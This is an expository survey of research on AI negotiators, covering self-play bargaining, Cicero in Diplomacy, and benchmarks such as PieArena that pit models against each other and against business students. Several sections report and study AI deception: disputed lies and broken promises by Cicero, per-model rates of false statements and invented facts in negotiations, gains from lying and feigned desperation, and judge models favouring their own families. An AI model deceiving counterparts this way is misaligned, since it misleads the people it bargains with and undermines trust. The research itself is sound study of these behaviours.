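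Two people would talk it over, and one would probably let the other have the ball. But agents also need shared expectations about how to negotiate, such as how many refusals come before a concession, or whether "Deal" accepts the last offer or introduces a new one. Agents can learn these habits too by practicing against a copy, and a stranger may not share them.

Diplomacy gives direct evidence that separately trained agents can learn incompatible habits. In the full game, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and can seldom advance without temporary allies. The players' scores always add up to the same total, but the guarantee for practice against a copy covers only two-player games, and with seven players some can gain together at the expense of others. DORA trained on a version without messages, in which players can signal only through their moves. One player's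 order to support another's attack works only if it matches the attack exactly.

One DORA agent then played against six copies of another, trained the same way from a different random start. An equally good player would average 14.3% of the score. The lone agent averaged 3% or 8%, depending on which of the two was outnumbered. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent based on human games, averaged 11%, while a single SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1%. Every lone agent scored below an equal share, as one would expect if the agents had learned different equilibria.

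### What self-play taught a language model

This theory makes self-play look like a poor way to train a negotiator. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, found that it could nevertheless help a great deal, at least with the models of the time. They used the books, hats and balls game and changed only the reward. If *X* is a player's own score and *Y* the counterpart's, the reward is

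*R* = *X* + *λY*

With *λ* = 0 this is the original game. With *λ* = 1 the game is fully cooperative, because each player receives the total. With *λ* = −1 it is zero-sum. The deal that gives the players 7 and 6 points would earn them rewards of 7 and 6 in the original game, 13 each in the cooperative version, and 1 and −1 in the zero-sum version.

Liao and colleagues started with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and gave it the rules but no example dialogues. Training went in rounds:

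1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which gives 1,000 records, one from each player's side.
2. The program averages the rewards and keeps only the records with an above-average reward.
3. The model trains on those records, and the next round begins with the updated model.

After up to ten rounds, Liao and colleagues tested the models with workers on Mechanical Turk. They invited 60 workers and collected 1,175 games, paying 20 cents per point in the original game and 10 cents per point in the cooperative one. The 2017 researchers had paid a bonus only for a perfect score, and Liao and colleagues found that this encouraged workers to rush.

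| Game and partner | Average score | Games ending in a valid deal | Pareto-optimal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 6.8% → 96.4% | 2.2% → 46.0% |
| Original, people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13.3% → 76.5% | 8.9% → 49.0% |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 → 12.1 | 6.8% → 91.0% | 5.8% → 89.6% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 → 11.6 | 32.7% → 64.0% | 16.3% → 38.0% |

The highest possible average in self-play is 7.5 in the original game and 15 in the cooperative one. The trained model also did better in self-play than GPT-4, a stronger model that scored 4.3 and 8.8 without that training. In the cooperative game with people, scores peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. The 64% rate of valid deals is from after the tenth round, so the two figures describe different versions of the model.

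These large improvements came mostly from learning to play the game at all. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items, got its own values wrong or made proposals that contradicted what it had just agreed to. It broke the format rules in 14% of original games and 56% of cooperative ones. After training, it broke them in fewer than 1%. People could steer the untrained model away from some of its mistakes and had a reason to do so in the cooperative game, which is why it scored 4.6 with them and only 0.7 with its copy.

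The bargaining itself improved little with training. In the original game with people, the model earned about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after, calculated by dividing its average score by the share of games that ended in a deal. Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion by correlating scores with the number of training rounds. In games with people, the correlation was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when they left out the games that scored nothing. Even after training, about half of the original games with people did not end in a Pareto-optimal deal.

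The model could learn about as much from a few hundred human games as from self-play. Liao and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on 300 successful dialogues from the 2017 data, and it scored 4.8 with people, compared with 4.9 after self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after this training raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

When the starting dialogues came from GPT-4 instead, the third round lowered the model's score with people from 5.8 to 3.6, while its score against a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. Liao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, but anyone who tested the model only against itself would find the drop with people hard to notice.

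In the original game, conversations also became shorter and used fewer different words. Liao and colleagues suggest that the filter removed long arguments from the training data because they often ended without a deal. In the cooperative game, conversations grew longer and the vocabulary held steady or expanded, probably because the players had an incentive to share information and often told each other their exact values.

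The share of messages that GPT-4 judged false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6% in the original game. Liao and colleagues contrast this with the deception reported in 2017. However, that share includes impossible proposals and broken agreements as well as lies about item values, so the drop may reflect fewer mistakes rather than more honesty.

Self-play has a theoretical guarantee only in the strictly competitive version of the game, yet the model trained on that version improved only against copies of itself. The copies reached more and more valid deals with each other, but the model made no significant progress against GPT-4 in 100 games per round. In a preliminary test with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

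The model had learned to enter the items its counterpart should receive instead of its own. If two copies agree that one takes the books and the other takes the rest, each enters the other's pile. The entries add up to the full pool, so the deal is valid. But when the model plays a person who enters their own pile as instructed, both enter the person's pile and the deal fails.

This does not contradict the zero-sum theorem. In the strictly competitive game, a player who claims everything can never score below zero, because that claim either conflicts with the counterpart's or wins the whole pool. The value of the game is therefore zero, and an agent can secure it without making a deal, so the guarantee is useless to anyone who wants a negotiator. Keeping the better half of a model's games is also not designed to find an equilibrium.

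Liao and colleagues say their positive results challenge the view that self-play fails when people must cooperate. They suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt to its copy, or that a model trained on many people's writing already behaves like a varied population. A simpler explanation is that the format of a valid entry is the same for every counterpart, so a model that learns it from a copy can use it with anyone. The theoretical concern is about habits that differ between counterparts, and this training seems to have taught the model few of those apart from the inverted entries.

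### Planning around what people do

If a game has many equilibria, an agent needs to know which one its counterparts are likely to play. Suppose that people who prefer books leave the ball to the other side in 70% of games. An agent that prefers hats then expects 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points from claiming the ball and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 from leaving it. If it had learned in self-play to leave the ball when it prefers hats, it would score 6 with its copy but an average of 1.8 with people.

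Simply imitating people would also settle who gets the ball, but an imitator copies their mistakes. Researchers at Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, combined the two approaches in a planning method called piKL. It assumes that each player wants to maximise

*u*(*π*) − *β* *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*)

where *π* is the player's strategy, *u* is its expected score given what the others do, and *τ* is the strategy of a model that imitates people. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two strategies. The formula is the same as the divergence penalty that keeps language models close to ordinary English, but piKL applies it to moves, and to every player's moves at once. The planner adjusts all the players' strategies in turn until they settle into an equilibrium of this modified game.

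An agent can use a high *β* to predict people, assuming they will mostly play as people do, and a low *β* to choose its own move, which leaves it freer to pursue points.

In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in a tournament without messages. In each of the 200 games, one agent played against six people. Two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, used a form of piKL in both training and play. Much like the 2017 negotiators, BRBot learned to score as highly as possible against a model that imitated people. DORA learned from self-play alone.

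| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull towards human play | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each agent played 50 games, with standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap between BRBot and Diplodocus but not the wider one between DORA and Diplodocus. In a larger test against a mix of other programs, the two Diplodocus agents scored 29% and 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, an agent trained only against an imitator learns to exploit mistakes that people rarely make.

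### Cicero

Later in 2022, the Meta researchers added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates privately with each of the other six players in English. Mike Lewis, who led the 2017 bargaining study, was among the researchers. Cicero composes a message in four steps:

1. It predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using piKL.
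2. It picks its own best move. From the moves the recipient seems likely to make, it also picks the one that would help Cicero most.
3. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits this pair of moves.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

Cicero replans each time it sends or receives a message. Its planner decides what to propose and its language model only words the proposal, much as earlier bargaining systems separated moves from wording. The language model learned from 40,408 human games with nearly 13 million messages. It is never trained on the reward, so the reward can't make it drift from English.

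Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute turns, against people who did not know they were playing a machine. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played at least five. No in-game message suggested that anyone had identified it as an AI.

It's less clear how much of this success came from negotiation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran another 24 games, this time telling people that a machine was playing. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if it were no better than the people.

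Before players talked, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded what each one planned to do. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient changed plans and made the suggested move. People and Cicero tried to persuade others equally often, in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people, while Cicero succeeded 10.9% of the time.

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, only some of which could send messages. The most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres, a gain too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies may need to talk less because they already plan alike, so this test could understate how much messages help with human allies. But the persuasion figures, which come from games with people, also suggest that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves.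 Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero knows which moves to make but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

### Was Cicero honest?

Cicero's developers wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit Q&A, the team's account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might abandon a move it had discussed but did not intentionally lie. An early outside article, The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, went further, stating that Cicero "always plays straight". Noam Brown, one of the developers, was more guarded, saying in Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the team filtered out the most extreme forms of deception but that the bot sometimes strategically leaves out information.

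In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues disputed the claim that Cicero was honest. They went through its games and found what they called premeditated deception, broken deals and outright lies. In one game it gave a human player the impression that it had a girlfriend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats the charge of premeditation, citing Cicero's promise to support England while it secretly arranged an attack with Germany.

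Cicero's design explains how both sides could find evidence for their view. Cicero bases messages about the current turn on the move it plans at that moment. But it plans again after every message, and it has only a weak incentive to keep its word because its own *β* is low. Messages about later turns are based on moves from the model that imitates people, so a promise about next year's alliance may not reflect any plan. Small talk isn't based on moves, and a remark about a girlfriend probably came from human chat in the training data. The filters also miss some mistakes. In a test on about 1,000 messages, the contradiction filter caught 65% of contradictions.

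"Premeditated" seems too strong for most of these cases, because it implies that Cicero already planned to break a promise when it made it. But calling Cicero honest is too generous, since making promises without planning to keep them misleads people even if no betrayal is planned. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could test individual cases by checking which moves Cicero planned when it sent each promise.

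Wongkamjan and colleagues counted how often players said they would make a move and then did not. Cicero did this in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did it in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases their program flagged were real broken commitments, and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. The count also includes changes of plan as well as lies. Still, the rates suggest that Cicero broke specific promises no more often than human players did.

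People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the 7.1% for messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more, labelling about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of those to other people. Knowing that a machine was in the game may have contributed to both differences. Players in the original league did not know, so Cicero may have benefited from trust they would not otherwise have given it.

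*Should I Trust You?* later used Cicero's model for estimating the value of a position to flag proposals from other players that are likely to be deceptive. May suggests that similar tools could help people decide whom to trust online.

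## Tournaments between language models, and a test against trained negotiators

Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves, so its victories are weak evidence that it bargained well. Negotiation benchmarks test bargaining more directly by having language models haggle with one another over a fixed set of possible deals, and researchers rank the models by what they get. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues at Yale ranked 13 models this way, then had one of them, GPT-5, negotiate against students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus when price was the only issue. It got 46.2% in a job negotiation with several issues, which was not significantly different from the students' share.

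### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a set of scenarios, each with at least two roles, such as a homeowner and a contractor. Each model gets private instructions that state its value function and walk-away value. The models exchange messages for a limited number of rounds, six in PieArena, and a program converts the final terms into points or dollars.

The program must first determine what the models agreed, which is hard to do from free conversation. A seller who writes that similar bicycles go for $80 might be making an offer or only describing the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by separating offers from talk. The models can write any message, but a price counts as an offer only if a model enters it with a special command. Other commands let the model accept or reject an offer,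 look up past prices or end the talks. PieArena allows offers in ordinary conversation, but both sides must finish by submitting the same contract in a fixed format.

The two roles in a scenario are seldom equally easy. If one model always played the contractor and the other the homeowner, their scores could differ because of the roles alone. Researchers therefore have each model in a pair play both roles, and Zhu and colleagues also alternate which side speaks first.

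### The first benchmarks

Two early benchmarks appeared in 2024. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced NegotiationArena, where four models traded resources, divided money and haggled over prices. A model could raise its payoff against GPT-4 by about 20% by pretending to be desperate. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues had models negotiate with copies of themselves and with each other. The strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones. Davidson and colleagues also called for skill ratings like the Elo ratings in chess, which PieArena later tried to produce.

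Abdelnabi and colleagues, also in 2024, extended the format to six parties negotiating over five issues, such as the height of a tower. Each party has a secret scoring sheet worth up to 100 points and a minimum score it will accept. After 24 rounds of proposals, the lead party makes a final one, which succeeds if at least five of the six parties, including the two with a veto, get their minimum.

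Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated this work with other models and found faults in both the program and the design. The models wrote private notes before each public reply, but the program showed those notes to everyone if a model left out the tag that marked its public reply. Most leaks of secret scores in the replication came from such formatting slips, so they are poor evidence that a model revealed its scores on purpose.

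Two more faults in the scoring program made the models look more successful than they were. It lowered the lead party's minimum by 10 points, and if the lead party's final proposal was unreadable, it scored that party's last readable proposal instead.

The design also made it hard to compare models. All five original games were about construction projects, and Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried only GPT-4 on the games beyond the first. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran three other models on all five, their performance varied too much from game to game to rank them objectively. They confirmed that models told to be greedy or obstructive made the group's results worse. They also added a measure of the lowest score any party received, because five parties can reach a successful deal that is bad for the sixth.

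### How PieArena chose and paired its models

Zhu and colleagues began with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. Each of these made six attempts at the site sale in which buyer and seller have incompatible requirements. Only 149 walked away every time, so more than a third agreed to an impossible deal at least once. The remaining models then made six attempts at a job negotiation, and only 20 produced a valid contract in all six. After the researchers removed unstable models and near-duplicates and added some new releases, they had 13 models. The leaderboard therefore compares models that could already complete a negotiation, which most of the original pool could not do reliably.

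The full dataset has more than 25,000 transcripts of models negotiating and 167 sessions with people. There are three kinds of match:

- In mirror-play, two copies of a model, or two students, negotiate a job offer. This tests how much surplus they can create together.
- In cross-play, different models negotiate a job offer, a licence for an invention and the price of a contractor's work. This tests how much of the surplus each can claim.
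- In the third kind of match, a student negotiates with GPT-5.

In cross-play, each model faced each of the 12 others six times in each role of each scenario, for a total of 432 negotiations per model. All the models then repeated the schedule with added planning tools.

### Correcting for role and first speaker

A simple win-loss record would treat a 51% share the same as a 90% share. Zhu and colleagues instead model the share itself. Let *y* be the share of the side in the first role. They assume that

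*y* ~ Beta(*μκ*, (1 − *μ*)*κ*)

*μ* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*η*))

*η* = (*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + *γx* + *φ*

The Beta distribution describes quantities between 0 and 1, such as shares. Its mean is *μ*, and a larger *κ* means results cluster more tightly around that mean. The two models' skills are *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The effect of speaking first is *γ*, and *x* is 1 if the first role opens and −1 if the second does. The built-in advantage of the first role is *φ*, which can differ between scenarios. If all these effects are zero, *η* is 0 and the expected share is one half.

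In the contractor scenario, without planning tools, GPT-5's estimated skill is 0.460 and Claude Opus 4.5's is −0.318, a difference of 0.778. Having the better role adds 0.477 to *η*. Speaking first lowers *η* by 0.158, and letting the other side open raises it by the same amount. These values give the following expected shares for GPT-5 in its best and worst positions.

| GPT-5's position | *η* for GPT-5 | Expected share |
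|---|---|---|
| Better role, speaks second | 0.778 + 0.477 + 0.158 = 1.413 | 80% |
| Worse role, speaks first | 0.778 − 0.477 − 0.158 = 0.143 | 54% |

The same two models can thus reach a very lopsided split or a nearly even one. Moving a model from the worse role to the better one changes *η* by 0.954, almost as much as replacing the lowest-ranked of the 13 models with the highest (1.010).

The penalty for speaking first is surprising, because research on human bargaining has found that the first offer pulls the final price towards it. But the first message may not contain a price, and a model that opens with a greeting leaves the first offer to its counterpart. The penalty was smaller in the scenarios with several issues, and indistinguishable from zero with planning tools.

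Zhu and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to nine tenths of the negotiations and predicting the rest, repeating this for each tenth. Its average error was about 14 percentage points, compared with 17 for Elo ratings. Leaving out the corrections for role and first speaker raised the error to 16 points.

### The leaderboard

The skill scores below pool all three cross-play scenarios and are relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zhu and colleagues set at zero. The margin of error is about 0.1.

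| Model | Skill, no tools | Rank, price only | Rank, several issues | Skill, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 3 | 8 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 6 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.00 | 9 | 3 | 0.16 |
| Grok 4 | −0.01 | 5 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.02 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 | 11 | 1 | 0.05 |
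| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 | 4 | 10 | −0.06 |
| Grok 3 Mini | −0.18 | 10 | 11 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 | 12 | 9 | −0.17 |
| o4-mini-high | −0.28 | 8 | 13 | −0.39 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | −0.36 | 13 | 12 | −0.29 |

(The two columns of ranks are for models without planning tools.)

GPT-5 has the highest score with and without tools, but only its lead in price haggling exceeds the margin of error. The seven models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-4.1 are practically tied. Their order also depends on how the formula weights the scenarios. Results varied about twice as much in the job negotiation as in the contractor scenario, so the formula gives the job negotiation less weight. Ranked by plain average share, Gemini 3 Pro would come third and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth, because both did well in the job negotiation.

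Models often rank differently when they negotiate only a price than when they negotiate several issues, and a single score for "negotiation skill" hides this. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first with several issues but eleventh with only a price, while GPT-4.1 ranks tenth with several issues and fourth with only a price.

The score also omits how often a model closes a deal and how much surplus the two sides create, both of which a user would care about. A failed negotiation has no surplus to share, so the ranking apparently covers only completed deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks fourth without tools although it closed only 84% of its negotiations, compared with 96% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed the largest shares in the scenarios with several issues, but two copies of it reached only 80% of the possible surplus in mirror-play, less than pairs of students did.

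Models that calculated more accurately than their counterparts did not negotiate a measurably larger share. Each model had to report what the final contract was worth to it. GPT-5.2 was right every time, while Grok 3 was right in 15% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 5%.

### What planning tools added

The planning tools are two extra steps before each message. In the first, the model writes private notes on every offer so far, what the counterpart has conceded, and which issues seem to matter most to the counterpart. It must label its guesses as guesses. In the second, the model plans its next message by choosing a goal, some tactics and a package to offer. The same language model does both the planning and the writing, whereas Cicero relied on a separate planner.

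In mirror-play without tools, three models created significantly more surplus than the 23 student pairs, who averaged 87% of the maximum, and six created significantly less. With tools, five models did better than the students and none did significantly worse. The tools improved six models significantly, and weaker models gained the most. GPT-5 had little room to improve because it had already reached 96% without them.

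These figures leave out negotiations that failed to produce a valid contract, which were more common with the tools. In mirror play, 240 of 260 negotiations succeeded without the tools and 222 with them. The table gives some of the widest contrasts.

| Model | Surplus in completed deals | Valid deals out of 20 | Surplus with failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% → 90% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
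| GPT-5 | 96% → 97% | 19 → 19 | 91% → 92% |
| Grok 3 | 85% → 96% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 86% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |
| All 13 models | 86% → 92% | 240 → 222 of 260 | 79% → 78% |

When failures count as zero, the average gain disappears. Some of the failures may have been mismatched final forms rather than breakdowns in bargaining, and 20 negotiations per model is a small sample. Still, the tools seem to have produced better deals but fewer of them, a trade-off the 2017 agents also faced when negotiating with people.

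Gains in cross-play are harder to measure because every model had the tools at the same time, so a model could fall in the ranking because its rivals improved more. Grok 3 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.2 fell from third to ninth. The extra notes also seem to have interfered with some models' arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued its own contract correctly in 80% of cases without tools and 57% with them.

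### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu and colleagues recruited their human negotiators from a business school's negotiation courses. They cite earlier research in which students with such training did about as well as professionals. The students' incentives included course credit, individual feedback and a $200 lottery for those who reached a deal.

In the price test, held in the last class, each student sold a small property to GPT-5, whose maximum price was $200,000 above the student's minimum. In a balanced sample of 68 completed deals, GPT-5 captured an average of $120,551 (60.3%) of this surplus and the students $79,449 (39.7%). The margin of error on the students' share runs from 35.5% to 44.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain GPT-5's advantage. GPT-5 took 58% without planning tools and 62% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant.

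A more serious problem is that the students were always the sellers and GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the test cannot separate skill from role. When two equally skilled models played the contractor scenario, the one in the better role got about 62% of the surplus. Nobody knows whether the property sale favours the buyer in the same way. Matches between students could have tested this, but Zhu and colleagues report none.

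The job negotiation was a fairer comparison because the researchers randomized the role and the first speaker. Students did it as a take-home assignment just after a lesson on trading concessions across issues. GPT-5 always had its planning tools. In 40 completed deals, the students averaged 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 46.2%.

The students' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 44.5% to 62.9%, so they might have been somewhat worse than GPT-5 or a good deal better. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides were equal as if one had an advantage, which is only moderate evidence that they were equally good.

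The two tests also don't show that people are better with several issues than with one. The students had extra coaching for the second test and played both roles in it. And GPT-5, the clear leader among models at price haggling, was only fourth without tools when there were several issues.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents played trading games within their own groups. People and language models earned about the same total surplus, although the language models made more conservative proposals. The statistical agents earned the most, with aggressive proposals that others often rejected. Because the groups played separately, the results don't show who would earn more if people bargained with the models.

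### How often the models lied

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 count false statements of fact in the transcripts by checking them against both sides' private instructions. GPT-5 was not told which models had played. The count includes false claims about a speaker's own limit, which bargainers usually tolerate, as well as invented facts such as a boss's refusal. These are the rates per 100 messages for some of the models, without planning tools.

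| Model | Price only | Several issues | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.0 | 47.9 | 39.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 33.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| o4-mini-high | 46.8 | 6.4 | about 20 |
| Grok 4 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 11.7 | 3.1 | about 6 |

Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that negotiators have few arguments when they discuss only price, apart from claims the other side can't check, such as costs or rival quotes. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often in the scenarios with several issues.

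In completed deals with several issues, a model that told one more lie per message than its counterpart got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. That is a small gain for about six extra lies in a full-length negotiation. A more typical difference in lying went with a gain of 1.9 points. The calculation controls for the models and the scenario, but it doesn't prove that lies caused the gain, because a model that holds out for more may also make more arguments, some of them false. It also excludes failed talks, so it would miss any deals lost because of lying.

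The lie counts are also uncertain because they depend on which model did the judging. Zhu and colleagues tried eight models as judges, and their counts agreed only weakly, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people also counted the lies in 96 transcripts. The correlation between their counts was 0.64, so people often disagreed about what was a lie too. GPT-5's counts were closest to the people's average, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with only 0.21 for DeepSeek-V3. The researchers chose GPT-5 for its performance on these same 96 transcripts, so the 0.76 may be slightly too high.

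Judges also treated their own model families differently. OpenAI's judges found about 6 more lies per 100 messages in transcripts from OpenAI models than the other judges did, while the Grok judge found about 8 fewer in transcripts from Grok models. Excluding same-family judgments moved no model by more than two places in the ranking. The judge can therefore separate very honest models from very dishonest ones, but a difference of a few points means little.

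A second judge, GPT-5.2, rated how suitable each negotiator seemed for repeat business. Better-rated negotiators got smaller shares, by about 1.8 points for a typical difference in rating. Decent behaviour may have reduced their shares, but conceding may also have raised their ratings. The judge could see who had conceded, and it had been told to reward openness about one's weaknesses and consideration for the other side's constraints.

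### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported what it called a new analysis of bargaining among five leading AI models. The article summarizes an item in a weekly Yale roundup and doesn't name the models or the paper. It is almost certainly about the study by Bergemann and colleagues, which has a largely Yale team and the same numbers of models and negotiations. That paper is dated April 21, 2026, so the experiment wasn't new in December. It used 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3, which were already old by then.

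Each of the five models bought from and sold to all five, including a copy of itself, for 25 pairings. Every pairing haggled over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon. For 400 products the buyer's limit was above the seller's, and for the other 200 no price could suit both. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain.

The most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. It got the highest share of the surplus and also closed the most deals. Bergemann and colleagues explain this as price discrimination, charging each buyer as much as that buyer will pay. A high opening price lets the seller come down slowly and find out at what price each buyer stops resisting. A buyer that concedes quickly reveals how much it can pay. As a buyer, the most accommodating model got the smallest share of the surplus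 and, less predictably, closed the fewest deals.

The stronger models took a similar share of the surplus whether the goods were cheap or expensive. The weaker models did well only on expensive goods, where the gap between the two sides' price limits was wide enough for a model to make mistakes and still do well.

The tournament included only five models, so these patterns don't prove that a tactic works. The researchers also gave every model the same expert advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measured how well each model followed that advice. Patience seems to help people as well. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers paid lower prices.

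The models rarely broke their limits. When no deal was possible, buyers accepted a losing price in at most 0.4% of negotiations, and sellers did so in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1). They did far better than the pool of models screened in PieArena, but the tasks differed. Bergemann and colleagues required each model to calculate its gain before accepting a price. In PieArena's site sale, the obstacle was a condition on the land's future use, which a model could not detect through any calculation about price.

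Bergemann and colleagues also used the same games to train two small models, Qwen3 with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Training the models to imitate examples of bargaining between models roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deals but lost part of the gain in share. They blame the reward they used, which gave the model no way to tell a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the 2017 agents when they faced people.

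### What else changes the result

Several other benchmarks suggest that a model's results depend on the position it bargains from. AgenticPay (2026), which has more than 110 tasks ranging from one-to-one haggling to markets with many traders, found that models did better as sellers than as buyers. This may be because sellers often name the first price, as they do in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. But GPT-5 did well as a buyer against the students, so the disadvantage isn't universal.

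AgenticPay also ranked the models differently from PieArena. Claude Opus 4.5 came first, ahead of GPT-5.2, and closed every deal. In PieArena's price haggling, where only the share of the surplus counted, Claude Opus 4.5 came eleventh and GPT-5.2 third. A model that settles quickly and reliably will look strong on AgenticPay but weak in PieArena's haggling.

Market conditions can matter as much as the role. AgoraBench includes settings such as monopoly, where the buyer has no other seller. The buyer's walk-away value is then low, so a high price may reflect that weakness rather than poor bargaining. Measuring each side's surplus from its own walk-away value partly corrects for this, but a side with a low walk-away value may still concede more.

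Telling an agent what its counterpart values may help little unless the agent can also resist ambitious offers. In the price-bargaining study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the better-informed side often failed to resist them.

The instructions that people write for their agents also influence their results. MIT Sloan describes a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations in which ruthless agents did not do best, contrary to what many entrants expected. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

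## Agents that bargain on people's behalf

When GPT-5 bargained with business students, its instructions listed the exact value of each outcome. People who send an agent to sell a bicycle or find them a book rarely give it such a list, so the agent has to work out what they want, often from a few minutes of conversation. It can then get a bad deal by bargaining weakly or by misunderstanding what the person wants.

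In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings in a market. A stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more than a weaker one and bought them for $2.45 less, but the employees rated both models' deals as equally fair. In the sequel, Project Swap, Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

### Two sources of a bad deal

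Suppose *u* is the owner's value function, after subtracting the price, and *v* is the agent's estimate of it. Let A be the best available deal according to *u*, B the best available deal according to *v*, and C the deal the agent actually makes. The owner's loss is

*u*(A) − *u*(C) = [*u*(A) − *u*(B)] + [*u*(B) − *u*(C)]

The first bracket is the loss from poor knowledge of the owner's wishes, and the second is the loss from weak bargaining.

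In an invented example, an agent can buy its owner either a lamp, whose seller would accept $15, or a snowboard, whose seller would accept $50. The agent knows the lamp is worth $40 to the owner. It thinks the snowboard is worth $90, but the owner already has one and values another at only $20. The agent buys the snowboard for $60.

| Deal | Gain, by the agent's estimate | Owner's actual gain |
|---|---|---|
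| A: lamp for $15 | $25 | $25 |
| B: snowboard for $50 | $40 | −$30 |
| C: snowboard for $60 | $30 | −$40 |

The owner ends up $65 worse off than with the lamp. Poor knowledge accounts for $55 of this, so a better negotiator with the same information could have saved the owner only $10.

### A market with two models

In Anthropic's week-long Project Deal, agents bought and sold items for 69 employees of the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. On the workplace chat service Slack, a program picked agents at random to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents could not consult the employees, and the employees did not approve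 the deals.

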